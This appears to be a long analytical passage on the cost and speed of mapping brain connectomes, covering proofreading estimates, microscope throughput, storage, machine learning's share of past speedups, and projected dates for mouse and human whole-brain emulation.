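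Divided among 70 million neurons, the 100,000 person-years come to 2.9 hours per neuron, and the cost comes to $100 to $300 per neuron. Those numbers are low for 2023. At 40 hours per neuron, the estimate for the local axon of a MICrONS pyramidal cell, a mouse brain would take 1.4 million person-years. At the speed of Motta and colleagues, it would take 2 million. Some of the difference is due to cell type, because pyramidal cells are among the hardest neurons to proofread and many of the mouse's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum. But the estimate also assumes that a person can proofread 2,500 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour, 20 times as fast as Motta's team and about nine times as fast as FlyWire's proofreaders, so it already seems to allow for large improvements.

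Zanichelli and colleagues say that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total cost, as does Payne (2024) in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*. This is true if the only other cost is imaging, but Payne's breakdown of the Wellcome estimate also includes $400 million a year for two years of alignment and segmentation. With that added, proofreading is 86% of the total at the low end of its estimated cost and 95% at the high end. Storing the raw images in the cloud, which Payne says would cost more than $1 billion, would lower the share to between 77% and 91%.

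### Proofreading after PATHFINDER

Dividing Wellcome's estimate of 100,000 person-years by the 84-fold gain projected in *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER* gives about 1,200 person-years. Rieger and colleagues started from 300,000 person-years for MoGen, and the same division gives about 3,600.

Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. At that speed, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years. This is a better estimate than Wellcome's 100,000 person-years divided by 84, which counts part of the improvement twice. If PATHFINDER's speed is 84 times the old speed, the old speed was 800 cubic micrometres per hour, and a mouse brain would have taken about 310,000 person-years. Wellcome's figure is based on proofreading three times as fast as that.

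It is less clear whether the baseline of 300,000 person-years is the lower estimate in Wellcome's report, as Rieger and colleagues say, or the upper one. At $35 an hour, 100,000 person-years would cost $7 billion and 300,000 would cost $21 billion. These match the two ends of Wellcome's cost range, which suggests that 300,000 was the upper estimate. But at about $12 an hour, 300,000 person-years would cost $7 billion, so it could be the lower one.

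The table converts the estimates to money at $35 an hour and at $10, the rate that Zanichelli and colleagues give for outsourced proofreading.

| Basis of estimate | Person-years | Time per neuron | Cost at $10 an hour | Cost at $35 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every neuron as slow as a MICrONS pyramidal cell | 1.4 million | 40 hours | $28 billion | $98 billion |
| Baseline used for MoGen | 300,000 | 8.6 hours | $6 billion | $21 billion |
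| Wellcome's summary | 100,000 | 2.9 hours | $2 billion | $7 billion |
| PATHFINDER, at 79 seconds per error | 17,600 | 30 minutes | $350 million | $1.2 billion |
| PATHFINDER, as projected | 3,700 | 6 minutes | $74 million | $260 million |

If proofreading takes six minutes per neuron, as PATHFINDER projects, and proofreaders cost $35 an hour, proofreading would cost about as much as imaging. At $10 an hour, it would cost between a quarter and two fifths as much. But six minutes is less than a quarter of the time FlyWire's proofreaders spent on a fly neuron, which is far smaller than a mouse neuron. The fourth row of the table uses the same error rate but assumes that people correct every error in axons, at the average speed of FlyWire's edits. Proofreading would then cost four to six times as much as imaging at $35 an hour, and somewhat more than imaging even at $10.

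PATHFINDER's result also comes from one block of cortex with unusually good images. Zanichelli and colleagues report a fivefold improvement in proofreading one type of pyramidal axon in a conventionally sliced piece of mouse hippocampus measuring 1 by 1 by 0.1 millimetres. They expect the same gain in cortex to cut the cost per axon from about $400 to $80. If every neuron cost $80, the whole brain would cost $5.6 billion.

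If proofreading falls to $260 million, alignment and segmentation would be the largest item, at $800 million. Payne expects more efficient networks, such as Sheridan and colleagues' local shape descriptors, to cut the cost of segmentation by a factor of 10 to 100. Automatic error correction also needs computing, but this costs little compared with human labour. Collins and colleagues cite an estimate that RoboEM, the program that steers along axons, costs 1/400 as much as human annotation of equal accuracy.

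### Faster electron microscopes

The Wellcome plan requires 100 microscope-years, so a single microscope would need 100 years. Collins and colleagues calculate that one microscope of the kind used for MICrONS would need 1,500 years. They assume that MICrONS used six, but Bae and colleagues report five, which would lower the figure to 1,250. The 61-beam microscope used for H01 would need 438 years.

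In a multi-beam microscope like this one, each beam scans its own small patch of tissue. Newer models have 91 beams and can record up to 3.6 billion voxels per second in short bursts. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that downtime and sample changes lower the long-run average to 100 to 200 million. The H01 microscope averaged about 50 million, assuming one byte per pixel. At 200 million voxels per second and a voxel size of 10 nanometres, one 91-beam microscope would take 79 years to image a mouse brain, and 20 of them would take about four years.

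Princeton has taken a cheaper approach with transmission microscopes. Its design deflects the beam across nine neighbouring patches before moving the stage, which eliminates eight of every nine stage movements. The developers estimate that four of these microscopes, running 65% of the time, could image a cubic millimetre in 37 days. At that rate, one microscope would need about 200 years to image a mouse brain. Collins and colleagues give 140 years, apparently assuming that the microscope never stops.

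The price of the machine matters as much as its speed. By Collins and colleagues' figures, $100 million would buy 25 of the 61-beam microscopes, which would take 17.5 years to image a mouse brain. The same money would buy 400 of the much slower MICrONS microscopes, which would take less than four years, or 200 of the Princeton ones, which would take about one year at 65% uptime. These comparisons leave out the costs of buildings, staff and maintenance, which would be lower with fewer machines. Operating costs could also be much higher than Wellcome allowed for. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of running an advanced electron microscope at $1,000 to $5,000 an hour. At the lower rate, 100 microscope-years would cost $876 million.

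Cutting the slices is less of a bottleneck. One machine that collects slices on tape can cut more than 4,000 a day, each about one square millimetre. At 40 nanometres per slice, it would need 8.6 years to cut a mouse brain. Laboratories have reliably cut slices of 3 by 3 millimetres. Cutting slices that size at the same daily rate would shorten the job to about a year. Quality is the harder problem, because thin slices can warp, fold or stain unevenly.

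Ion-beam thinning allows laboratories to cut thicker sections, which are easier to handle. Collins and colleagues describe sections 100 to 10,000 nanometres thick. A broad ion beam removes a layer from each section between images. A 500-nanometre section would replace 12 or 13 conventional slices, leaving fewer cuts where tissue could be lost.

As with focused ion beam milling, the voxels can be very shallow, which helps segmentation but requires more images. Stripping 10 nanometres at a time produces four times as many images as cutting slices 40 nanometres thick, unless wider pixels compensate. PATHFINDER's developers tested it on images made this way, so its low proofreading cost may depend on a more expensive form of imaging. A budget that combines that proofreading cost with the cheapest microscopes could be too low.

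### Light microscopes and X-rays

Expansion microscopy needs only a light microscope, which is much cheaper than an electron microscope. The version closest to a complete connectome is LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics), which expands tissue sixteenfold. Its developers imaged nearly 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours, at about 17 million voxels per second. They segmented the images with flood-filling networks and had people proofread the result. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable to the best electron microscopy methods.

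One LICONN microscope would take about 390 years to image a mouse brain, slightly less than the $4 million microscope that imaged H01 would take. The LICONN microscope records fewer voxels per second, but each voxel covers more than four times as much tissue. It is an ordinary confocal microscope, which many laboratories already have. LICONN can also show proteins in the same images, including those that mark excitatory and inhibitory synapses and some gap junctions, which are difficult to see with EM.

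Light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane of tissue at once, are much faster. The Allen Institute's ExA-SPIM records 946 million voxels per second and costs $175,000 to $250,000. It takes 24 hours per colour to image a mouse brain expanded threefold. But its resolution after fourfold expansion is only 250 nanometres across and 750 deep, which is fine enough to follow a few labelled neurons through the brain but not every neurite. Collins and colleagues calculate that even with 24-fold expansion, its voxels would be 42 nanometres wide and 104 deep, too coarse for a connectome. A new lens should improve the resolution to 50 to 150 nanometres across, depending on the expansion.

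Their fastest projection uses a lattice light-sheet microscope, which has finer resolution but cannot image deep into tissue. Its developers therefore put the tissue in a gel that ultraviolet light dissolves. After the microscope images the top layer, the light removes it to expose the next. In 10 days the team imaged the part of a mouse brain that processes smell, expanded twofold to about 259 cubic millimetres. Some dendrites and synapses were still too small to reconstruct. Collins and colleagues expect 4.5-fold expansion to make the voxels fine enough to reconstruct them. At the same speed, one microscope could image a mouse brain in 4.7 years with that expansion.

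| Microscope | Voxel size (nanometres) | Price each | Microscope-years per mouse brain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICrONS transmission EM | 4 × 4 × 40 | $250,000 | 1,500 | Measured on a cubic millimetre |
| 61-beam scanning EM | 4 × 4 × 33 | $4 million | 438 | Measured on a cubic millimetre |
| LICONN | 9.7 × 9.7 × 25.9 | – | 390 | Measured on 0.001 cubic millimetres |
| Beam-deflecting transmission EM | 3.6 × 3.6 × 45 | $500,000 | about 200 | Projected at 65% uptime |
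| 91-beam scanning EM | 10 × 10 × 10 | – | 79–158 | Projected from average scanning speeds |
| Axially swept light-sheet, 24-fold expansion | 17.7 × 17.7 × 17.7 | $104,000–120,000 | 155–227 | Projected by combining separate studies |
| Lattice light-sheet, 4.5-fold expansion | 12.4 × 12.4 × 30 | $300,000 | 4.7 | Projected from a test at twofold expansion |

The 4.7 years is the least certain number in the table. Expansion spreads the dye through a larger volume, so the tissue is dimmer and may need longer exposures. A whole expanded brain is too big for these microscopes, and Collins and colleagues knew of no reliable way to cut the brain, before or after expansion, and then trace neurons across the cuts. Adding barcodes with seven rounds of staining, as in the PRISM test, would increase the imaging time from 4.7 microscope-years to 33, which is still less than half the lowest projection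 for EM.

E11 Bio, the group behind PRISM, predicted in December 2024 that a mouse connectome could be possible within five years, at a hundredth of the cost. According to Payne, the plan was to increase the volume imaged about tenfold every year. The PRISM test covered 0.01 cubic millimetres, so reaching 500 would take nearly five tenfold increases. Schons also forecasts about five years and $100 million, from combining expansion, barcodes and PATHFINDER, but later in the same essay he puts the cost of a first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars.

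X-rays penetrate thick tissue without destroying it, so they could greatly reduce cutting. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an early study that imaged blocks of 300 by 200 by 1,000 micrometres at a resolution better than 100 nanometres. A later one reached better than 40 nanometres, enough to see individual synapses, by freezing the tissue and embedding it in a resin that resists radiation damage. The method requires a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Demand for time on these machines far exceeds supply. X-ray imaging of a whole mouse brain has so far resolved cells but not synapses, and resolving synapses at that scale would require better detectors.

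### An exabyte of images

A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ cubes (voxels) 10 nanometres wide, so a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷. At two bytes per voxel, the images would take up 10¹⁸ bytes, or one exabyte (1,000 petabytes). Wellcome's figure of about 500 petabytes corresponds to one byte per voxel. Voxels 25 nanometres wide would reduce the exabyte to 64 petabytes, but they are coarser than the limit Collins and colleagues set for tracing every neurite.

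Estimates of storage costs differ even more. Hard disks cost about $11 per terabyte in 2023, so enough disks to hold an exabyte would cost $11 million. Payne's figure for cloud storage is nearly a hundred times as high. A cloud provider also charges for servers, electricity and backup copies, and a project would keep paying for as long as it kept the images.

Compression could make either option affordable. Collins and colleagues cite a neural network that shrinks EM images by up to 128 times without significantly harming the segmentation. It would reduce an exabyte to about 8 petabytes, four times the raw data from MICrONS. However, the compression loses some image detail. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that the first whole-brain projects should keep enough detail to show synaptic vesicles and other small structures, because nobody yet knows which details will matter.

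The flow of data is manageable. Recording an exabyte over five years means saving about 6 gigabytes per second across all the microscopes. Experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider handle about 50 terabytes per second after filtering, roughly 8,000 times as much. A mouse project could also compress each batch as it arrived, so it would never have to store the whole exabyte uncompressed.

### The ten-cubic-millimetre projects

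In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched BRAIN CONNECTS, a five-year, $150 million programme with 11 projects. Two of them each planned to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, about ten times the MICrONS volume but only 2% of the brain.

Harvard leads the first, a $33 million project to map the hippocampal formation. Its partners include Princeton, the Allen Institute and Google Research, which contributes computing and analysis but receives no NIH money. NIH RePORTER's *BRAIN CONNECTS*, the public record of the grant, describes the aim as showing that the methods could scale to a whole mouse brain. The grant runs from September 2023 to August 2028.

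The team planned to use two 91-beam microscopes, one at Harvard and one at Princeton, with ion-beam thinning (Mindplex's *First map of neural connections of a mouse brain at the synapse level*). Drug Target Review reports that they expected to collect 50 terabytes a day and 10,000 terabytes in total, which would take 200 days of continuous imaging. At the average speeds that Zanichelli and colleagues give for these microscopes, imaging 10 cubic millimetres at a voxel size of 10 nanometres would take 10 to 19 months. By either estimate, five years leaves plenty of time for preparation and repairs. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging the whole brain on a similar five-year schedule would take 40 to 50 microscopes, at least twice as many as Wellcome assumed, and 200 to 250 microscope-years instead of 100.

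The Allen Institute leads the second project, which received about $6.1 million in its first year. The project follows a loop of connections from the cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus and back to the cortex. The team planned to use transmission microscopes that view each section from several angles, and to link the neurons to cell types defined by gene activity. Because the loop runs through distant parts of the brain, the project tests whether a team can follow axons farther than is possible within a single cubic millimetre of cortex.

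Changes in NIH's funding priorities seem to have disrupted the Harvard project in early 2025. Zanichelli and colleagues reported later that year that its technical work appeared to be continuing without NIH support. Public sources do not make clear how much of either volume the teams had imaged by late 2026, or whether Harvard's funding had been restored. In 2026, Schons still gave the programme's targets as scanning about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and having the infrastructure for a complete connectome by 2033.

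Many MICrONS researchers have joined the effort to map a whole mouse brain. Zimmer (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that the mapping would take decades or centuries with the methods of the time, and that the researchers would need new techniques to finish within a decade.

Britain has also invested in faster imaging. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a 2024 award to the laboratory where Brenner's group mapped the worm's nervous system. The laboratory asked for £15.2 million for equipment, including the country's first multi-beam electron microscope. Its plans for the mouse cover regions below the cortex that link sensation and movement, not the whole brain. It also aims to study how learning changes the fly brain.

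Davi Bock, whose laboratory imaged FAFB, has also chosen smaller projects over a larger connectome. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that he is building an imaging pipeline at the University of Vermont for researchers who have no access to high-speed electron microscopes. They will be able to request comparisons between samples, in neuroscience or other areas of biology. According to Wellcome's summary, a whole mouse connectome would be most useful if accompanied by many smaller volumes that include activity recordings or molecular labels from the same tissue.

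## How much of the speedup came from machine learning

For the fruit fly, machine learning probably cut the human labour of tracing neurons by a factor of 10 to 25. It reduced the cost of a connectome by much less. How much calendar time it saved depends on how many people would otherwise have traced the neurons by hand.

### Human hours

Tracing a whole fly brain by hand would have taken an estimated 600 to 1,100 person-years. Proofreading FlyWire's segmentation took about 33 person-years, so labour fell by a factor of about 18 to 33. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an average of 11.2 hours for each neuron traced by hand in FAFB. At that rate the whole brain would have taken 780 person-years, which makes the gain 24-fold. They also cite a proofreading time of 19 minutes per neuron, which would make the gain 35-fold. But that figure comes from a paper published three years before the finished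 map, and at that speed proofreading the brain would have taken 22 person-years instead of 33.

FlyWire's proofreaders also had better editing software than the people who traced by hand, which explains some of the fall in labour. The 2019 segmentation of FAFB provides a cleaner comparison because it was tested against hand tracing on the same images, where it made tracing 5.4 to 11.6 times as fast. That test measured only the effect of segmentation, but FlyWire also saved labour by detecting synapses automatically. Marking the map's roughly 50 million synapses by hand would have added an estimated 35 person-years, bringing the total to 68. Tracing by hand would have taken 9 to 16 times as long as that, which is fairly close to the speedup measured on FAFB. Automatic synapse detection then accounts for a further factor of two.

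The main uncertainty is how much faster hand tracing could have become with better software. The webKnossos paper reported that its software made tracing 4 to 13 times as fast as the best tools of the time, without any neural network. If better software had only tripled the speed of tracing in FAFB, the gain from machine learning would shrink to 6- to 11-fold. Nobody has tried such software on a large scale in the adult fly, where the thin twigs would probably limit the benefit.

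These totals also leave out the work of colouring in training examples and writing the software. Later projects can reuse much of that work, so leaving it out matters less with each new map.

The measured gains in mouse cortex are smaller. Automatic segmentation roughly halved the labour of reconstructing Motta and colleagues' small block, and it lets people finish a very long axon in MICrONS up to four times as fast.

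### Cost per neuron

The usual evidence for falling costs is a series of inflation-adjusted estimates by Zanichelli and colleagues. Schons gives the figures for the fly and for rodents in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. Multiplying each cost per neuron by the number of neurons gives the implied total cost.

| Brain or nervous system | Cost per neuron | Neurons | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
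| Worm (1986) | $16,500 | 302 | $5 million |
| Fruit fly (2024) | $214 | 139,255 | $30 million |
| Larval zebrafish (2025, unfinished) | about $100 | about 100,000 | $10 million |
| Mouse (not yet attempted) | about $1,000 | 70 million | $70 billion |

The first three are best estimates of the whole cost, from preparing the tissue to proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that nobody can yet draw a precise historical trend for reconstruction methods, because projects differ in computing, image quality and what they set out to reconstruct.

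The zebrafish figure is the least certain because proofreading was still under way. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons puts the cost of the zebrafish datasets that combine brain activity with wiring at more than $10 million since 2019. Divided among 100,000 neurons, that is also about $100 per neuron. However, the money paid for activity recordings as well as the connectome, and the remaining proofreading will add to the total.

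The $1,000 figure for rodents is probably too high for an average neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that proofreading even the local axon of a pyramidal cell, one of the hardest kinds of neuron to trace, costs about $400 in wages, or $500 to $1,000 if a laboratory hires a reconstruction service.

Even the number of neurons depends partly on what is counted. Virtual Fly Brain's *How many neurons are in the fly brain?* explains that totals shift by tens of thousands depending on whether a project includes fragments cut off at the edge of the volume, or segments that nobody has proofread. Adding or removing 20,000 neurons would change the fly's cost per neuron from $214 to $187 or $250, respectively.

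From the worm to the fly, the cost per neuron fell 77-fold. Most of that drop would have happened without machine learning. Without it, the fly's cost per neuron would have been $214, minus the wages for FlyWire's proofreading, plus the wages for 11.2 hours of hand tracing.

| Hourly wage | Proofreading, per neuron | Hand tracing, per neuron | Total cost per neuron with hand tracing | Saving from machine learning |
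|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5 | $112 | $321 | 1.5-fold |
| $35 | $17 | $392 | $589 | 2.8-fold |
| $75 | $36 | $840 | $1,018 | 4.8-fold |

A fly connectome traced by hand would still have cost 16 to 51 times less per neuron than the worm's. This estimate is rough because it ignores the cost of managing hundreds of tracers and what hand tracing would have saved on computing. But only a very large correction would make machine learning the main cause of the 77-fold fall in cost per neuron.

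Scale explains much of the rest. The worm project spread the cost of inventing its method, including an abandoned computer system, over only 302 neurons. The fly connectome cost about six times as much in total but contained 461 times as many neurons.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a summary of the work by Zanichelli and colleagues, projects that the cost per neuron will fall to about $1 by 2030. The cost halved about every five years from 1986 to 2025, and it would have to halve every nine months to reach $1 by 2030.

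The budget behind such projections depends on minimal proofreading and on one facility mapping several mouse brains. Schons estimates $150 million to $250 million for the facility and $30 million to $90 million for each brain. The first brain would therefore cost $180 million to $340 million including the facility, or about $2.60 to $4.90 per neuron. Schons suggests that the average could fall below $50 million per brain, or about 70 cents per neuron. Reaching that average would take eight brains at the lowest of these costs and would be impossible at the highest, since each brain would cost $90 million even without the facility.

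### What else made the work faster or cheaper

Shared editing software may have helped FlyWire mainly by attracting contributors, since scientists who wanted only a few neurons could correct the reconstructions of those neurons and leave the results for everyone else.

Volunteers and lower-paid teams lower the cost of proofreading but not the hours it takes. FlyWire's 66,000 hours of proofreading would cost $660,000 at $10 an hour and about $5 million at $75. Unpaid hours from online game players still count toward the person-years.

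Better staining and cutting reduce labour indirectly, by preventing errors that people would otherwise have to fix. Zanichelli and colleagues name missing slices and other imaging defects as a primary cause of those errors, and poor alignment as a dominant cause of errors in automatic tracing. Alignment has improved so much that, in some cases, only 0.06% of image pairs are still misaligned. Much of that improvement is due to machine learning, because trained networks now align the images, as they did for FlyWire.

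Cheaper storage made the large projects possible. The worm group's computer had a 22-megabyte disk, and the raw images of FAFB would have filled 4.8 million such disks.

Segmentation also takes less computing time now, though not only because of better chips. According to Schons, segmenting a mouse brain on 1,000 graphics processors would have taken 226 years with the methods of 2022 and would now take one or two. The 226-year figure is for flood-filling networks. Sheridan and colleagues' method needs less computation and would take about 2.3 years on the same processors. The choice of network could therefore explain nearly all of the speedup, leaving a factor of about two at most for the chips.

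Microscopes have also become cheaper. Schons mentions a group that used refurbished electron microscopes, which imaged about as fast as new ones for a tenth of the price.

### Which step held up each project

Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* reports that mapping the worm's nervous system took more than ten years, most of it spent tracing neurites from one printed image to the next.

The larval fly was similar. According to Science News Explores' *Scientists mapped every nerve cell in this insect brain*, the project began 12 years before the map appeared. The map itself took five years, including more than a year of imaging.

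For the adult fly, the delay was more evenly divided. The first five years, from 2013 to 2018, included building the microscopes, and the imaging took only 16 months. The next six years went mostly to segmentation and proofreading. Seven people, the full-time equivalent of FlyWire's proofreaders, would have needed about 110 years to trace the brain by hand.

Proofreading is now the slow step in larger or newer projects. Five microscopes imaged the MICrONS volume in six months, and people were still correcting its axons years later. A team published images of a whole larval zebrafish brain in 2022. By 2025 software had segmented the images and located the synapses, but Zanichelli and colleagues expected proofreading to take a few more years.

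### Why the credit has no single division

Suppose a connectome takes 10 years to image and then 90 years to trace. Better microscopes cut the imaging to one year, and machine learning cuts the tracing to nine. The total falls from 100 years to 10, a tenfold speedup. How much of it came from machine learning?

The answer depends on which improvement comes first, because the times of the two stages add while speedups multiply.

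| Order of improvements | Speedup from imaging | Speedup from machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging first | 1.1-fold (100 to 91 years) | 9.1-fold (91 to 10 years) |
| Machine learning first | 1.9-fold (19 to 10 years) | 5.3-fold (100 to 19 years) |

The factors in each row multiply to ten. Machine learning appears to give a larger speedup when it is counted second, because the microscopes have already removed most of the time that machine learning could not reduce.

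The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint gain, averages each improvement's contribution over every order in which the improvements could be added. Speedups multiply, so the average has to use their logarithms. The base-10 logarithm of the total speedup is 1. Machine learning contributes 0.96 in the first order and 0.72 in the second, for an average of 0.84. Imaging contributes 0.04 and 0.28, for an average of 0.16. By this method, machine learning gets 84% of the credit.

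Counting the years saved gives a different answer. Machine learning saves 81 of the 90 years, or 90%, in either order. But that share is fixed only if the stages are independent, and in connectomics they are not. For example, the hemibrain's finer images made its segmentation more accurate, so some of the proofreading time saved should be credited to the microscopes.

The same method gives a rough division of the speedup for the adult fly. One microscope would have needed 2.7 years of continuous recording to image FAFB at conventional speed, and 45 days at the new system's average speed. A team of 25 full-time tracers, about as many as the hemibrain had, would have needed 31 years for the 780 person-years of hand tracing, and 16 months for FlyWire's proofreading. The total falls from 34 years to 1.4. If the imaging improvement is counted first, it contributes a factor of 1.1 and the lower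 tracing labour a factor of 22. If the labour reduction is counted first, imaging contributes 2.8 and labour 8.5. By the Shapley value, 83% of the speedup came from the lower labour and 17% from imaging.

These shares change a great deal with the assumptions.

| Full-time tracers | Microscope time | Credit to lower tracing labour | Credit to faster imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Continuous recording | 93% | 7% |
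| 25 | Continuous recording | 83% | 17% |
| 250 | Continuous recording | 52% | 48% |
| 25 | Idle as often as for FAFB | 51% | 49% |

With 250 tracers, hand tracing would have taken only about three years, so slow microscopes would have mattered nearly as much. The last row assumes a conventional microscope would have been idle for the same share of the time as FAFB's equipment. Imaging at the conventional speed would then have taken 29 years instead of the actual 16 months. That estimate is probably too high, because much of the idle time was spent developing and repairing new equipment.

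The tracing labour column also includes gains from better editing software and practice, so machine learning's share of the speedup is somewhat smaller than these percentages. With FlyWire's actual staffing, machine learning still accounts for most of the speedup.

### Amdahl's law and the mouse

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up only one part of a job. If that part takes up a fraction p of the original time and becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

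S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the example above, tracing takes 0.9 of the time and becomes ten times as fast, so S is 1 / (0.1 + 0.09), or 5.3. Even if tracing took no time, S could not exceed 1 / (1 − p), or 10, because the imaging would still take ten years. The same formula can be applied to cost instead of time.

Proofreading makes up 86% to 95% of the cost of mapping a mouse brain, excluding storage, according to the 2023 Wellcome estimates. If PATHFINDER's projected 84-fold gain in proofreading holds, the whole project would be about 7 to 16 times cheaper. Even free proofreading would make it only 7 to 20 times cheaper, or about 4 to 11 times cheaper if cloud storage adds $1 billion to the cost.

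The possible speedup in calendar time is even smaller. In E11 Bio's rough schedule, imaging takes five years, alignment and segmentation two, and proofreading 7 to 15. Eliminating proofreading would cut the total from 14 to 22 years down to seven. The same advance can cut human labour 84-fold and costs about tenfold, but calendar time only two- to threefold.

Schons calculates that proofreading would cost about as much as imaging and storage once it became 50 to 100 times cheaper, depending on wages. It would have to become 500 times faster to keep pace with the microscopes. A 500-fold gain would reduce Wellcome's figure of 100,000 person-years to 200, which 40 people could complete in the five years that imaging takes. With 400 proofreaders, a 50-fold gain would be enough to finish in the same time.

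After an 84-fold gain in proofreading, imaging and computing would make up 81% to 93% of the remaining cost, so further progress would depend mostly on them. E11 Bio expects its barcoding method to reduce the cost of a whole-brain connectome at least 100-fold. On Wellcome's figures, free proofreading alone could not achieve that. Imaging and segmentation would also have to become 5 to 14 times cheaper, and E11 Bio is counting on savings in both.

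Some of the remaining steps may be hard to speed up. Schons doubts that gains from AI will multiply across the whole process of building a brain emulation, because its dozens of steps depend on one another. Many involve handling tissue, such as fixing, staining and cutting a mouse brain, and chemistry and physics set how long they take.

### Was segmentation or imaging decisive?

The history of FAFB is the best evidence that segmentation sped up the work. When the images came out in 2018, the accompanying hand tracing covered about 120 neurons, less than 0.1% of the brain. Laboratories traced more over the following years, but only in the circuits they were studying. The complete map came from the same images after neural networks had realigned and segmented them, so better microscopes cannot explain the difference.

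The case for imaging is that researchers were using convolutional networks to find the boundaries of neurons by about 2007, more than a decade before FAFB provided the first published images of a whole adult fly brain detailed enough for tracing. The larval fly also shows that people can map a small brain without automatic segmentation, but any tracing, by people or programs, requires images.

Images are necessary, as that argument shows, but for the fly, segmentation probably contributed more to the speedup than faster imaging did. One conventional microscope could have recorded FAFB in 2.7 years of continuous work, and a few of them could have shared the job. Hand tracing required hundreds of person-years, which no laboratory or consortium offered to supply.

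For a whole mouse brain, imaging is likely to be the main bottleneck if the projected gains in proofreading hold. No one has yet imaged a whole mouse brain in enough detail to trace all its neurons. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that this would take 80 microscope-years, even with the latest multi-beam machines, so even a perfect segmentation program could not trace the whole brain until years of imaging were done.

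If proofreaders instead have to correct every error in PATHFINDER's axons at FlyWire's average speed, proofreading would cost $1.2 billion at $35 an hour, slightly more than imaging, alignment and segmentation combined. Better networks could then still save as much money as better microscopes and cheaper computing together.

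## What the trend implies for whole-brain emulation

In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, invited specialists in neuroscience, computing and brain scanning to a two-day meeting on emulating the human brain. According to the meeting notice, Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* (2007), it seemed that extending existing technology could achieve this. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) then set out a roadmap. Fight Aging!'s *A Preliminary Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation* quotes their conclusion that emulating a brain at the level of neurons and synapses needed only modest gains in microscope resolution. They expected automating the scanning and image processing to be harder, and called for a research push on inferring how neurons function.

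*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) correctly predicted that emulation would need only modest gains in microscope resolution but harder advances in automation. Electron microscopes could already resolve a fly's neurites, and most of the later effort went into tracing them. Cheaper connectomes do not solve the remaining problem of inferring how neurons and synapses function.

### From cost per neuron to a date

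The summary of the State of Brain Emulation Report compares its projected cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030 with budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one, or about $14 and $1.16 per neuron. At $1 per neuron, the mouse map would cost $70 million and the human map $86 billion, both under budget.

The choice of budget for a human connectome is subjective, however. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons assumes $1 billion, which would require a cost of about one cent per neuron. In his longer guide, he compares a human connectome with past projects that cost around $10 billion each, such as the Human Genome Project and the James Webb telescope. A $10 billion budget would allow about 12 cents per neuron.

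The cost history behind the projection covers only three projects, on the worm, the fly and the larval zebrafish. Zanichelli and colleagues supplement it with experts' estimates of current costs. The zebrafish connectome was still unfinished, so only two of the projects had produced complete maps, 38 years apart.

With so few data points, the trend depends on the starting point. From the worm to the zebrafish, the cost per neuron halved about every 5.3 years. From the fly in 2024 to the zebrafish in 2025, it halved in about 11 months, close to the nine months the projection requires, but this figure comes from comparing a finished fly map with an unfinished zebrafish map.

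The points also measure different things, since the worm, fly and zebrafish have small neurons, while the projection of $1 per neuron is for the mouse, whose neurons currently cost about $1,000 each to map. The table shows when each budget would become sufficient under different assumptions, starting from 2025.

| Target | Needed per neuron | From $100, halving every 5.3 years | From $1,000, halving every 5.3 years | From $100, halving every 9 months |
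|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse for $1 billion | $14 | 2040 | 2057 | 2027 |
| Human for $100 billion | $1.16 | 2059 | 2077 | 2030 |
| Human for $10 billion | $0.12 | 2077 | 2094 | 2032 |

The projected dates span 30 years for the mouse and more than 60 for the human, which is too wide a range to plan around. Even the later dates for the human may be too early, because a human brain has about twice as much tissue per neuron as a mouse brain, and imaging costs depend on volume.

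### Schons's dates

Schons bases his dates for emulations on expert interviews as well as trends. He assumes generous funding for all of them, and for the mouse and human dates he also assumes that an emulation of a smaller brain succeeds first.

| Brain | Optimistic date | Conservative date | Cost of the first emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | 2028–2033 | – | about $100 million |
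| Mouse | mid-2030s | mid-2040s to mid-2050s | about $1 billion |
| Human | late 2040s | late 2060s to late 2090s | tens of billions of dollars |

The time between mouse and human depends heavily on how fast costs fall. Schons reasons that a thousandfold reduction would take about 20 years at the pace of Moore's law, the historical trend in computer chips, and perhaps less than ten at the pace of DNA sequencing. His optimistic dates for mouse and human are 12 to 14 years apart. At the rate connectome costs have fallen since 1986, the same reduction would take 53 years.

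Schons's budget for a human emulation also assumes much cheaper equipment. He estimates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at current prices for microscopes and storage, which is more than he allows for the whole emulation. He says costs could easily be ten times higher.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, also gives three to eight years for the fly and zebrafish and "a few decades" for people. It reports on the work by Schons and his co-authors, so it is not independent support.

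Older forecasts were later or vaguer. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives Sandberg's median date for whole-brain emulation as 2064. In Carboncopies' *Where We Go From Here*, written about a decade after the 2008 roadmap, a contributor said they would be "extremely surprised" by success within 20 years and equally astonished by failure within 100.

Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would be generic brains without anyone's memories. None of his dates refers to copying a particular person.

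### Scanning a human brain

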